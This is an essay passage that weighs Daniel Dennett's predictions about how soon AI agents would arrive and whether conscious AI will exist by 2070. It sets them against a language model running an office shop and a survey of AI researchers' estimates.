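Dennett expected artificial agents to take longer to arrive than they did. In June 2019 he told Shevlin that deep learning had produced new "fabrics", which engineers would have to combine before they had an agent, and that this was "still a long way away". Less than six years later, a language model was running the office shop. He was right that a trained network would need other parts, since the model running the shop depended on notes and tools. He had also said that nobody could have a conversation with Watson, the IBM program that won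 the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, without an enormous amount of further work, but chatbots now converse with anyone. Dennett admitted in the same interview that the success of deep learning had already surprised him.

Dennett warned the public against overestimating machines, but he underestimated how soon they would improve. His warning could still be right, because people can trust current systems too much even if later ones improve faster than he expected. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that people sometimes do.

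His forecast about consciousness is harder to check. In 2020 he told Tufts Now that he didn't expect conscious AI in ten, twenty or fifty years, so the forecast runs to 2070. A program's success at running a shop has not refuted it, because running a shop doesn't show that the program is conscious. Some philosophers hold that experience is something beyond the control of behaviour, and for them even running the shop perfectly wouldn't settle whether the program was conscious. Dennett had more reason to take such agents into account, because he thought that consciousness was for control. He also thought that people differ from other animals in being able to notice and reflect on their own noticing. By his standards, an agent that reliably examined and revised its own policies would be some evidence against his forecast.

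AI researchers are less confident than he was. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which the median researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist in 2024, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. If the chance rose steadily between 2034 and 2100, it would reach about 50 per cent by 2070.
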